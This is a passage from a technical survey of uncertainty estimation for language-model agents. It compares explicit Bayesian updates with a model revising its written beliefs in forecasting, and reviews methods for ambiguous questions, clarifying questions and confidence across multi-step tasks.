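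One question was whether WorldAtlas.com would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model started at 50% and fell to 5% after reading that such renamings usually fail. It rose to 65% after finding the president's executive order, and stayed there through several more searches. When it submitted its forecast, it combined signs it had already seen that the site used fixed map images, which take years to update, and dropped to 28% without a new search. The name did not appear in time. A program that multiplies in each finding once, as it arrives, can't reassess earlier findings as the model did here.

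For the comparison, Murphy replayed the same evidence on 80 questions, which had 154 outcomes because some resolved on several dates. Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical each search result was under each outcome, and a program used those ratings to update the probabilities. Murphy tried eight versions, varying the information given to the model for its ratings. The table shows the Brier Index scores for four of them (higher is better).

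| Method | Best exponent | Brier Index | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model revises its written belief | – | 70.4 | 0.083 |
| Explicit update: summarized results, earlier summaries and written evidence | 0.35 | 65.7 | 0.103 |
| Explicit update: full results and written evidence | 0.35 | 64.9 | 0.097 |
| Explicit update: full results only | 0.05 | 63.1 | 0.114 |
| Explicit update: full results and full history | 0 | 63.1 | 0.117 |
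| Prior alone (market price or 50%) | – | 63.1 | 0.117 |

These indexes correspond to Brier scores of 0.088 for the written belief, 0.117 for the best explicit update and 0.136 for the prior. The explicit update improved on the prior by about two fifths as much as the written belief did. It also relied on the written belief, since the model saw the belief's list of evidence, without the probability, when it gave its ratings. Without that list or the summaries, the best exponents were 0 to 0.05, so the update worked best when the evidence changed the prior little or not at all. Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio was worse still, because the answers were too large and often had the wrong sign.

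Murphy chose each exponent on the same 80 questions used to score it, so the explicit updates would probably do somewhat worse on new questions. This advantage makes the result against them stronger. Other features of the test may have favoured the written belief. The agent chose its searches to suit its own beliefs, and a program might have needed different evidence. Most of Murphy's agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that supplied the ratings. The sample is too small to rank the explicit versions. For example, removing the written evidence from the best exponent's ratings raised the Brier score by 0.0057, with a 95% interval from −0.0122 to 0.0290.

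In a separate test of whether the written belief helps, Murphy ran the same agent with and without it on about 400 questions, using three models and averaging five runs per question.

| Model | Brier Index without written belief | Change with written belief | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

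The written belief clearly helped the two Gemini models but not GPT-5.4. Nearly all the gains came from questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, where the prompt included the crowd's current forecast. Without a written belief, all three models scored lower on these questions than the crowd's forecast alone, which had an index of 81.5. With a written belief, Pro rose from 78.9 to 84.2 and Flash from 79.1 to 83.1, while GPT-5.4 fell from 80.4 to 79.8.

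Murphy doesn't know why the models differed. The written belief cut the typical spread between Pro's five forecasts on these questions from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0, and Flash's from 10.5 to 3.2, but slightly widened GPT-5.4's. The benefit may therefore come from keeping the model consistent over a long search.

The written belief might replace the older evidence. In a smaller test with Pro, Murphy kept only the latest belief and search result at each step. The agent's index was 75.1, compared with 72.7 for the agent that kept its full history. The difference could be due to chance, since the comparison covered only 92 questions.

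### Why estimated likelihoods are the weak point

Recent reasoning models can already do the arithmetic, so moving it into a program gains little. The model still has to judge how strong the evidence is, which is harder.

A rating of how typical something is can be a poor substitute for its probability. Suppose someone rolls a six, and the question is whether the die is fair or always lands on six. A six is a perfectly typical roll for either die, so a model could reasonably rate it 10 under both hypotheses. Judging by these equal ratings, the roll is uninformative, but a six is six times as probable with the loaded die. Similarly, an article about peace talks may be typical whether or not a treaty follows, and still be much more probable in one case.

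Bayes' rule needs likelihoods only up to a constant factor, so Amin argues that dividing the ratings by ten is enough to make them usable. This works only if the ratings are proportional to the likelihoods, so that an 8 means the evidence is twice as probable as a 4. The instructions describe 7 to 9 as "quite typical" and 4 to 6 as "somewhat typical", and these labels don't imply a proportional scale.

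The rating scale also limits how far any one finding can move the probability. With ratings from 0 to 10 and 0.5 added to each, the largest possible ratio is 10.5/0.5 = 21. The exponent of 0.35, which keeps repeated reports from counting too much, reduces this to 2.9. If the prior is 30% and a search finds an official announcement that settles the question, the probability should rise to nearly 100%, but the formula raises it only to 55%.

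Dependence between findings is hard to fix by asking better questions. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the second finding given both the hypothesis and the first finding. Amin avoids estimating this by assuming that a CV and a phone interview are independent once the applicant's quality is known. But someone who presents themselves well may do better in both, whatever their ability. Murphy asked the model to take earlier evidence into account, but giving it the full history made its ratings useless, perhaps because the history was so long. The results of a single search averaged 7,571 characters, and shortening them to summaries of about 800 characters helped a little.

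### Counting repeated answers

AutoDiscovery avoids asking for likelihoods by counting the model's answers. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, built it to find surprising patterns in scientific data. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and measures how much the result changes the model's opinion. It asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true before showing it the result, and *n* times afterwards. If *k* counts the "true" answers in each round, the program's final probability is

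$$\frac{1 + k_{\text{before}} + k_{\text{after}}}{2 + 2n}$$

This is the mean of a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. With 30 answers in each round, all "true" before the result and half "true" afterwards, the probability is 46/62, or 74%.

In February 2026, the team added a test of whether the model could do this updating itself. GPT-4o initially assigned a 96% probability to the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. The researchers then showed it 25 facts supporting the hypothesis and 25 contradicting it. The model's probability fell to 51%, as if the prior had played no part, while the explicit Bayesian update gave 74%.

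This shows that a program can preserve a prior that a model drops, but the example covers only one hypothesis and one older model. The 74% also depends on an arbitrary choice of how many answers to draw in each round. It is close to the average of 96% and 51% because the program gives both rounds equal weight. Drawing 300 answers after the evidence instead of 30 would have given about 55% from the same facts. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, equally strong facts on each side would cancel and leave the probability at 96%. Agarwal and colleagues have since added a weight for the evidence, which the user sets and which works much like a tempering exponent.

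The formula also assumes that the second round of answers reflects only the evidence. If a better model had already combined the evidence with its prior, the program would count the prior twice.

Another problem with counting "true" answers is that a model 75% sure of a hypothesis may answer "true" nearly every time, so the count makes it look almost certain. The February update tries to fix this by offering five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and scoring them from 0 to 1 in equal steps. The model can also decline to comment, which leaves fewer answers and therefore a less certain prior.

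AutoDiscovery's other results support comparing a model's probabilities before and after it is given the evidence. Experts were surprised by 67% of the findings selected this way, but by only 11% of those selected by asking the model directly whether a finding was surprising. However, subtracting the first probability from the second might have worked as well, so the results aren't evidence for Bayes' rule in particular.

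*BayesAgent* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combines repeated answers with the model's stated probabilities. The model first lists latent variables, which affect the answer but which it can't observe directly, such as whether the search results are relevant to the question. It also describes how these variables depend on one another. For each new question, the model estimates the variables and then gives a probability for each possible answer.

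The program treats these probabilities as a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two options. It then asks the model the question *n* times. If the model's probability for option *k* is *p*ₖ and it gives that answer *n*ₖ times, the final probability is

$$\pi_k = \frac{n_k + \lambda p_k}{n + \lambda}$$

The prior counts as much as λ extra answers. Suppose the model gives three options prior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then chooses the first option five times and the second option once. With λ = 4, the final probabilities are 70%, 22% and 8%.

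Huang and colleagues report better calibration on tasks including ScienceQA, a set of 4,241 science questions that can require combining text, image captions and search results. In one example, a system without latent variables was very confident even though its tools had returned irrelevant information, while BayesAgent gave the answer low confidence.

These gains may have little to do with Bayesian updating. The formula is a weighted average of stated probability and agreement, and the program fits λ on questions with known answers. It therefore resembles recalibration, with the advantage of using two sources of confidence. It also shares the main weakness of agreement. If a model gives the same wrong answer 100 times and λ is 4, the formula assigns that answer a probability of at least 96%.

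### Uncertainty about prompts and choosing what to ask

Textual Bayes applies Bayes' rule to the prompt. The wording of an instruction affects a model's answers, and nobody knows which wording is best. Textual Bayes therefore treats the prompt as an unknown quantity and samples many versions of it, favouring those that fit the labelled examples:

$$P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{prompt}) \times P(\text{examples} \mid \text{prompt})$$

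The system answers a new question with several sampled prompts and combines the results. If 60% of the prompts lead to one answer and 40% to another, the first gets a confidence of about 60%. The likelihood comes from examples with known answers, so the model doesn't have to judge the strength of evidence. But the method can only detect uncertainty when changing the prompt changes the answer.

BED-LLM, by Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), uses probabilities to decide which question to ask next. The name refers to Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that chooses experiments by their expected information gain:

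$$\text{gain} = H(\text{now}) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\bigl[H(\text{after the answer})\bigr]$$

*H* is the entropy of the hypotheses, here measured in bits. If a shark, a dolphin, a horse and an eagle are equally probable, the entropy is 2 bits. Asking whether the animal lives in water leaves two animals whatever the answer, so the entropy falls to 1 bit and the gain is 1 bit. Asking whether it is a shark leaves three animals 75% of the time, and the expected gain is 0.81 bits. Asking whether it is beautiful gains nothing if yes and no are equally likely for every animal. The same calculation works for choosing a clarifying question to ask a user.

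Likelihoods are much easier to use here than in rating web pages, because a yes-or-no question has two possible answers and the model needs to estimate only the chance of a yes for each animal. These estimates are probabilities, so the meaning of the scale is clear. But recent reasoning models did about as well with a simple prompt in Filbry and colleagues' comparison, so the external calculation is probably more useful for models that can't reason well about which question to ask.

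### The case for a Bayesian controller

*Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system should make decisions consistent with Bayes' rule even if its language models do not. It proposes putting Bayes' rule in the controller, the part of an agent system that decides which model or tool to use next and when to stop. The controller keeps probabilities for the few things that matter to the decision, such as whether a program will pass its tests or which of three faults caused an outage. It treats the models' messages as evidence, like readings from imperfect sensors.

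They give two main reasons for keeping these probabilities outside the model. First, token probabilities measure uncertainty about text, and a model can be sure of its next word while the outcome of the task is in doubt. Second, models don't reliably update as Bayes' rule requires. The second reason is now weaker because some of its evidence comes from Falck and colleagues' tests of older models.

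The proposal differs from Amin's and Murphy's methods in where the likelihoods come from. Papamarkou and colleagues want to learn them from records of earlier tasks with known outcomes. If *q*(*y* | *z*) is the learned probability of outcome *y* after message *z*, and *p*₀(*y*) is the outcome's overall frequency, the controller's belief *r* changes by

$$r_{\text{new}}(y) \propto r_{\text{old}}(y)\left(\frac{q(y \mid z)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

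Suppose half of an agent's programs pass their tests, but only 20% of those that a safety checker warns about pass. A warning then lowers the odds of passing from 1:1 to 1:4, which divides them by 4. This factor comes from the pass rates, so no model has to judge how typical the warning is. If the controller gave a program an 80% chance of passing and α is 1, a warning lowers that to 50%.

The controller then compares the expected costs of its possible actions. Suppose it is 80% sure that a program works, releasing a faulty program costs $100, and a human review costs $15. Releasing the program now has an expected cost of $20, so review is better. A test that always reveals faults would let the controller release the program 80% of the time and send it for review otherwise, at an expected cost of $3. That is $12 less than sending it straight to review, so the controller should run the test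 if it costs less than $12.

The exponent can differ between sources, so that an unreliable agent has less influence. One suggested rule for setting it lowers an agent's weight as its total prediction error grows, but that total grows every time the controller uses the agent. A good agent with an average logarithmic penalty of 0.1 over 100 tasks has a total of 10. An agent no better than a coin flip has an average penalty of about 0.7, so after five tasks its total is about 3.5 and it would get the greater weight. Using the average penalty instead would correct this.

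Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that learned likelihoods can also be wrong, especially when the tasks change or several agents share the same model, data or prompts. They suggest checking the controller's calibration as new outcomes arrive, and using stronger tempering or asking a person if calibration gets worse. They also accept that ordinary prompting works well on short tasks where mistakes are easy to fix. They expect a Bayesian controller to matter more on long tasks with many tools, but they report no experiments that test this.

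Murphy's results are evidence against asking a model to rate likelihoods, but they provide little evidence about learning them from records. Learning likelihoods from records suits work such as programming, where the same tools run thousands of times and tests show whether the code works. It is harder to apply to forecasting, because each question is different and the outcome may not be known for months.

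The argument about costs holds whether the model or the controller does the updating. A controller could let the model revise a written belief, correct the resulting probability using past outcomes, and then choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Papamarkou and colleagues allow for this when they suggest treating a model's stated probability as another piece of evidence to calibrate. The correction may not always be needed, since Murphy found no clear overall gain from applying Platt scaling to the agent's forecasts when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

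## Experiments with ambiguous questions and instructions

A model's answers may vary because it lacks knowledge, because the question is ambiguous, or because the question has several right answers. Most confidence scores combine these causes in one number, even though each cause calls for a different response. Some methods separate them by answering each reading of a question, or by tracking the details a user has left out.

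### Five cases

| Case | Example | What would reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A question with two readings | "What is the capital of Georgia?" (the country or the US state) | A question to the user |
| A question with several right answers | "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" | Nothing, and nothing needs to |
| An instruction that omits a detail | "Find me a shirt", without a size or colour | A question to the user |
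| Conflicting or noisy evidence | Two news reports give different death tolls for one earthquake | More knowledge, such as a better source |
| A random world | "What will this fair die show?" | Nothing |

When a question has two readings, a system can often answer both, for example "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the state". This doesn't work for the shirt, which could come in dozens of combinations of size and colour. Even then, if the system can find the user's size in an earlier order, it may not need to ask.

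Agreement between repeated answers can be a misleading measure of confidence. If a model answers the Civil War question with "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half, it is always right, so its confidence in either answer should be 100%, but the agreement between its answers is only 50%.

When sources conflict, a model may assign high confidence to an answer because it was given only the bad source. *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025) found that correct information in the prompt raised both accuracy and confidence, but that uncertainty scores based on token probabilities did not reliably show when the information was misleading.

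For a random event, a model's confidence should equal the event's probability. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails point out that token probabilities may not match it. A model asked to roll a die might write "four" with a token probability of 0.9, although the chance of a four is one in six.

### Input clarification ensembling

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the wording of the question. The method has four steps:

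1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "Georgia means the country" and "Georgia means the US state".
2. The model being tested answers each clarified question ten times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning.
3. A program averages the answer shares over all the readings and computes the entropy of the result. This is the total uncertainty.
4. The program also computes the entropy for each reading separately and averages these values. Subtracting this average from the total leaves the disagreement between readings.

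As a formula, with *X* for the question, *C* for a clarification and *Y* for the answer,

$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid X)}_{\text{between readings}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{C}\bigl[H(Y \mid X, C)\bigr]}_{\text{within readings}}$$

The middle term is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification. It measures how much knowing the intended reading would reduce uncertainty about the answer. The table shows three invented cases, each with two readings.

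| Case | Answers to one reading | Answers to the other | Total | Between | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Georgia, model knows both | 10 Tbilisi | 10 Atlanta | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Capital of Georgia, model less sure | 9 Tbilisi, 1 Batumi | 8 Atlanta, 2 Savannah | 1.106 | 0.693 | 0.413 |
| Clear question about a date the model doesn't know | 5 for 1910, 5 for 1912 | 5 for 1910, 5 for 1912 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

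In the middle row, the four cities have average shares of 45%, 5%, 40% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 1.106. The two readings have entropies of 0.325 and 0.500, which average 0.413. In the last row, the two "readings" are rewordings of a clear question, so they produce the same answers. The top and bottom rows have the same total, so a score such as semantic entropy could not distinguish a model that needs to ask the user from one that needs to look something up.

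Hou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 with two datasets. AmbigQA contains real search questions that people labeled as ambiguous or clear, and the test used 200 of them. AmbigInst contains instructions that ChatGPT wrote to be plainly ambiguous, along with clear versions. AUROC here is the chance that a random ambiguous input gets a higher score than a random clear one.

| Score | AUROC on AmbigQA | AUROC on AmbigInst |
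|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence that the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Disagreement between generated readings | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Disagreement between the dataset's own readings | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The last row shows that finding the readings is the hard part. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading a Wikipedia page or two. For example, a model may not consider that the lowest number on the FM dial depends on the country. To help GPT-4 generate readings, Hou and colleagues showed it the 16 most similar training questions before it clarified each AmbigQA question. In another version, they fine-tuned a small model to write the clarifications, which gave an AUROC of 0.671. The model that answered the questions stayed frozen in both versions.

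Splitting the uncertainty did not make the total less useful for detecting wrong answers. On 200 ordinary search questions, the total had an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy. The method takes considerable computation, since four readings with ten answers each require generating 40 answers. A system could also use the readings by showing them to the user, who then picks the intended one.

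The method assumes that all ambiguity comes from the input. If a question has several right answers, the model still gives different right answers to each clarified version. The uncertainty therefore appears within each version and looks like missing knowledge.

### Why several right answers break common scores

A question with several right answers has a correct set of probabilities instead of one correct answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare these correct probabilities, *p*\*, with the model's probabilities, *p*:

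$$\underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p^*_i}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. A good uncertainty score should be high when this part is high.

If a question has only one right answer, entropy is a good guide to how much probability the model gives that answer. High entropy means no answer has a high probability, so the right one can't either. A model with low entropy can be confidently wrong, but such mistakes must be rare if it does well on average. Tomov and colleagues prove versions of both statements.

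Neither statement holds when several answers are right, as a case with two possible answers shows.

| Model's probabilities for A and B | Entropy | Epistemic part if only A is right | Epistemic part if A and B are equally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

The model with the higher entropy has the larger error if only A is right, but no error if both answers are right. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the model's answer probabilities alone can distinguish these two cases. Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem, because each may favour a different right answer. For example, if three models are asked to name one part of the fire triangle, and one always says heat, another fuel and the third oxygen, they disagree completely although all three are right.

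To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions for which the correct probability of each answer was known. They took questions from two existing datasets and counted how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%. The new datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

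The table shows how often each score correctly ranked two questions by the size of the epistemic part, where 0.5 is chance. The figures are averages across the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each TriviaQA question has one right answer.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
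| Disagreement among the three models | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Small network reading the activations | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

All four scores worked on TriviaQA and did little better than chance on the other datasets. The pretrained versions showed the same pattern. Among the questions with the widest spread of right answers, many scores gave a backwards ranking, so high entropy was a sign that the model knew more.

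These results depend on what counts as an error. A model that always answers "Elsa" when asked to name a princess in *Frozen* is never wrong, but Tomov and colleagues count it as having a large error because Anna has 33% of the Wikipedia mentions. Their measure is sensible for testing whether the model knows all the answers, but a user who wants one princess will be satisfied with Elsa. The correct probabilities are also debatable, since how often Wikipedia mentions a fact is only a rough guide to how often a model should state it. The Wikipedia counts did agree closely with those from a much larger collection of web text.

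Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, counted any valid answer as correct, which is a more practical standard. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several, and one is missing a piece of context. They tested the same three models as Tomov and colleagues. They measured the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding answers by their score works no better than discarding them at random, and 1 if it removes all the wrong answers first. Each cell gives the ratio for questions with one right answer, then for questions with several.

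| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.611, 0.640 | 0.605, 0.484 | 0.533, 0.530 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.594, 0.585 | 0.564, 0.461 | 0.539, 0.550 |
| Stated confidence | 0.427, 0.201 | 0.437, 0.338 | 0.572, 0.400 |

Semantic entropy and answer probability got clearly worse only for Gemma. This decline is much milder than the collapse Tomov and colleagues found, and the different standards probably explain much of the gap. A model that knows nothing about a subject will scatter its answers more widely than one choosing between two answers it knows. Entropy can therefore help find wrong answers even if it can't show how well the model knows the full set of answers.

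The drop in stated confidence is surprising, because asking a model whether its answer is correct should work well for questions with several right answers. P(True) did even worse, with ratios of −0.04, 0.04 and 0.31 on these questions. These models are small, so larger ones may judge their answers better.

### Deciding when a question is worth asking

Models often answer ambiguous questions without asking what the user meant. When Goloburda and colleagues removed a necessary detail from each question, for example by changing a named region to "that region", Llama asked for clarification or declined to answer 3.5% of the time, Qwen 0.7% and Gemma never. The prompt told the models to provide only the answer, so these rates are probably lower than in ordinary conversation. But *CLAIM* (2026) reports that in earlier benchmarks, too, models that answer well don't reliably ask for missing information.

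In 2023, researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind presented KnowNo, a robot planner and an early system for deciding when to ask for help. Suppose a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction then keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks for help. With a threshold of 15%, the robot would ask for help if the model gave the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 40%.

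The usual conformal guarantee applies, but KnowNo does not determine why several actions remain. The instruction may be ambiguous, or the model may lack the information that metal is unsafe in a microwave. In the second case, the robot asks a person a question whose answer it could have looked up.

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE-Agent, a system that does not rely on the model's confidence. It works with software tools, which require specific details such as a phone number or a date. The model lists the tool calls the user might mean and leaves unknown details blank. A program then calculates a belief for each call by multiplying one factor for each detail. The factor is 1 for a known detail, 1/*n* for an unknown detail with *n* possible values, and 0.0001 for an unknown detail with unlimited possible values.

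The model also suggests questions, and the program scores them:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{best belief after the answer}\bigr] - \text{best belief now} - \lambda \times \text{times already asked}$$

The difference between the two beliefs is called the expected value of perfect information. It measures how much more likely the agent becomes to choose the right call, whereas expected information gain measures the reduction in entropy. The last term discourages the agent from asking about the same detail again. Suri and colleagues set λ to 0.5, and the agent stops asking when the best score is less than a tenth of its best current belief.

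Suppose a user wants to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number. The agent gives each number a belief of 0.5. An answer would raise the highest belief from 0.5 to 1, so the question scores 0.5. This is above the limit of 0.05, so the agent asks. If the reply doesn't help, asking again would score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the agent picks a number. If the user says "call Alex from work" and only one Alex has a work number, the agent makes the call without asking.

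Suri and colleagues compared SAGE-Agent with other frozen systems on tasks involving documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. A language model simulated the user. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on ambiguous requests.

| System | Tool calls with the right details | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Agent that chooses questions by entropy over possible solutions | 45.6% | 3.42 |
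| Agent prompted to look for ambiguity first | 54.3% | 2.07 |
| Agent that also sees the tools' specifications | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

The paper's abstract reports relative gains of 7% to 39%. SAGE-Agent's lead over the best alternative was 4.0 percentage points, which could be due to chance because results varied so much between tasks. The reduction in questions is much clearer, although SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 unnecessary questions per task when the request already contained all the details it needed.

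SAGE-Agent's beliefs are also crude. It treats all possible values of a missing detail as equally likely, even though most people texting a friend, for example, would probably use the same number as last time. The experiments measured successful tool calls and the number of questions the agent asked, so they don't show whether its beliefs are calibrated.

A more serious problem is that the score treats all mistakes as equally bad. If "cancel my subscription" could refer to either of two services, a wrong guess might cost the user $50, while a wrong guess between two fonts takes a few seconds to fix. In both cases the most likely reading has a probability of 0.5, so both get the same score. *Value of Information* (2026) addresses this by comparing the expected benefit of asking a question with the user's effort in answering it. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online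 shopping, its method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

When an agent gives one confidence number for each action, a low number could mean that the choice is hard or that the request is incomplete. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent write two numbers at every step. Action confidence is how sure the agent is that the action will help complete the task as it understands it. Request uncertainty runs from 0, when the request is complete, to 1, when it lacks critical details. If request uncertainty reaches a set threshold, a program makes the agent ask the user instead of acting. For example, an agent shopping for a shirt might have low action confidence because there are 40 similar shirts, or high request uncertainty because it doesn't know the size. It should ask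 the user only if the size is missing.

Matsnev tested this with five models, including GPT-5.1, on simulated shopping and household tasks. Half the tasks lacked necessary details. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that came on incomplete tasks) with recall (the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

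On the household tasks, F1 with the two-number method was 73% higher on average than with a single confidence number, and 36% higher than with a method that also kept earlier confidence numbers in the agent's context. On the shopping tasks, the two-number method had the highest F1 for all five models.

These percentages are relative, so they don't show how good the agents were. Half the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked on every task would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. If only one request in ten were incomplete, the same agent's F1 would be 0.18, and a threshold that worked well in these tests might produce far too many questions.

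Matsnev argues that prompting is the only practical approach for commercial models, because access to them is limited and sampling at every step is expensive. This is mostly fair, but the method then depends on the confidence that models state, which is usually too high. SAGE-Agent shows an alternative in which a program counts the missing details without using any stated confidence.

Programming is a harder test because an agent may not notice that a detail is missing until it has read the code. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) removed information from the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. It compared a standard single agent with a system in which one agent looks for missing information while another writes the code. The single agent resolved 61.2% of the tasks, and the two-agent system resolved 69.4%, which is close to the result for agents that received complete instructions.

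*Ask or Assume?* also describes the divided system's uncertainty as well calibrated, meaning that the system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. This behaviour is useful, but it is a weaker property than calibration in the usual sense.

### Whether the epistemic–aleatoric split suits agents

*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric poorly suits systems that talk to people, partly because researchers define the terms in contradictory ways. Suppose a learner has ruled out every possibility except that a coin always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but almost zero if it means how many remain.

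Researchers also disagree about which errors count as aleatoric. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves errors that no amount of data removes. Some researchers call these errors aleatoric for that reason, while others call them epistemic because fitting a curve would remove them. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to estimate separately in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of many methods in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they contained nearly the same information.

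Their objection about conversation is more specific to agents. If a user asks for "the best route" without saying how they are travelling, the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But if the agent can ask, a single reply removes the uncertainty, which is supposed to be possible only when it is epistemic. Uncertainty that looks epistemic can also turn out to be irreducible, as when an agent searches for a missing fact and finds that the sources conflict and no better ones exist.

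Kirchhof and colleagues instead recommend research on uncertainty from underspecified requests and on how agents can reduce it by asking follow-up questions. They also want agents to explain in words why they are unsure, which options remain and what information would help, because a single number can't convey this.

Matsnev accepts the criticism and replaces the split with action confidence and request uncertainty. Lin and colleagues add that methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty often assume independent data, but the data from an agent's run isn't independent. Tomov and colleagues keep the split but restrict it to ambiguity that no clarification could remove, and define both parts by a formula. Their results are a good reason not to abandon the split entirely, since a score that doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from the existence of several right answers can fail badly.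 Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the traditional terms and numerical scores remain useful in some areas.

A workable compromise is for an agent to classify uncertainty by what it can do about it, which can change with the circumstances. For example, an agent working overnight can't ask its user about a missing detail, so it has to treat the uncertainty as irreducible for now, choose an assumption that is easy to reverse, and report that assumption in the morning.

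### Matching methods to kinds of ambiguity

*CLEAT* (2026) groups methods for deciding when to ask a clarifying question into prompts, thresholds on a score, and training. The table includes only methods that leave the answering model's weights unchanged, which excludes training it, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. None of the methods in the table is designed for requests that rest on a false premise, which *CLEAT* tests separately from requests with missing information. Such requests can look complete and unambiguous, and the agent has to correct the user.

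| Source of uncertainty | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge, one right answer | Agreement or semantic entropy | Misses errors that the model repeats every time |
| Two or more readings | Input clarification ensembling | The model may not think of the intended reading |
| Several right answers | Ask whether the given answer is acceptable | Small models judge this poorly |
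| Several plausible actions for a robot | KnowNo's conformal sets | Doesn't separate an ambiguous instruction from a weak model |
| Missing detail in a tool call | SAGE-Agent's beliefs over possible calls | Treats all mistakes as equally costly |
| Missing detail in a longer task | Separate request uncertainty, or a separate agent that looks for gaps | Depends on the model noticing the gap |
| Conflicting or noisy evidence | Look for better sources and update the probability | Reports that copy one another can look like independent evidence |
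| Random outcome | Calculate the odds and state them | Token probabilities may not match the odds |

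## Studies of agents judging their own multi-step work

If a task requires ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the whole task can succeed anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time. An agent can therefore be perfectly calibrated at every step and still lack a calibrated forecast for the whole task. Most studies ask the agent for that forecast directly. Its forecasts are usually much too high, and they often distinguish successful runs from failed ones little better than chance.

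### Why multiplying step confidences fails

Lin and colleagues use a two-step agent and a fair coin to prove that calibrated confidence in each step does not determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose both steps succeed only if a single flip lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

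For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both succeed depends on the correlation ρ between them:

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_k = \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

Each σ is the standard deviation of a step's outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, the product of their success rates is 81%. A correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes raises the true probability that both succeed to 85.5%.

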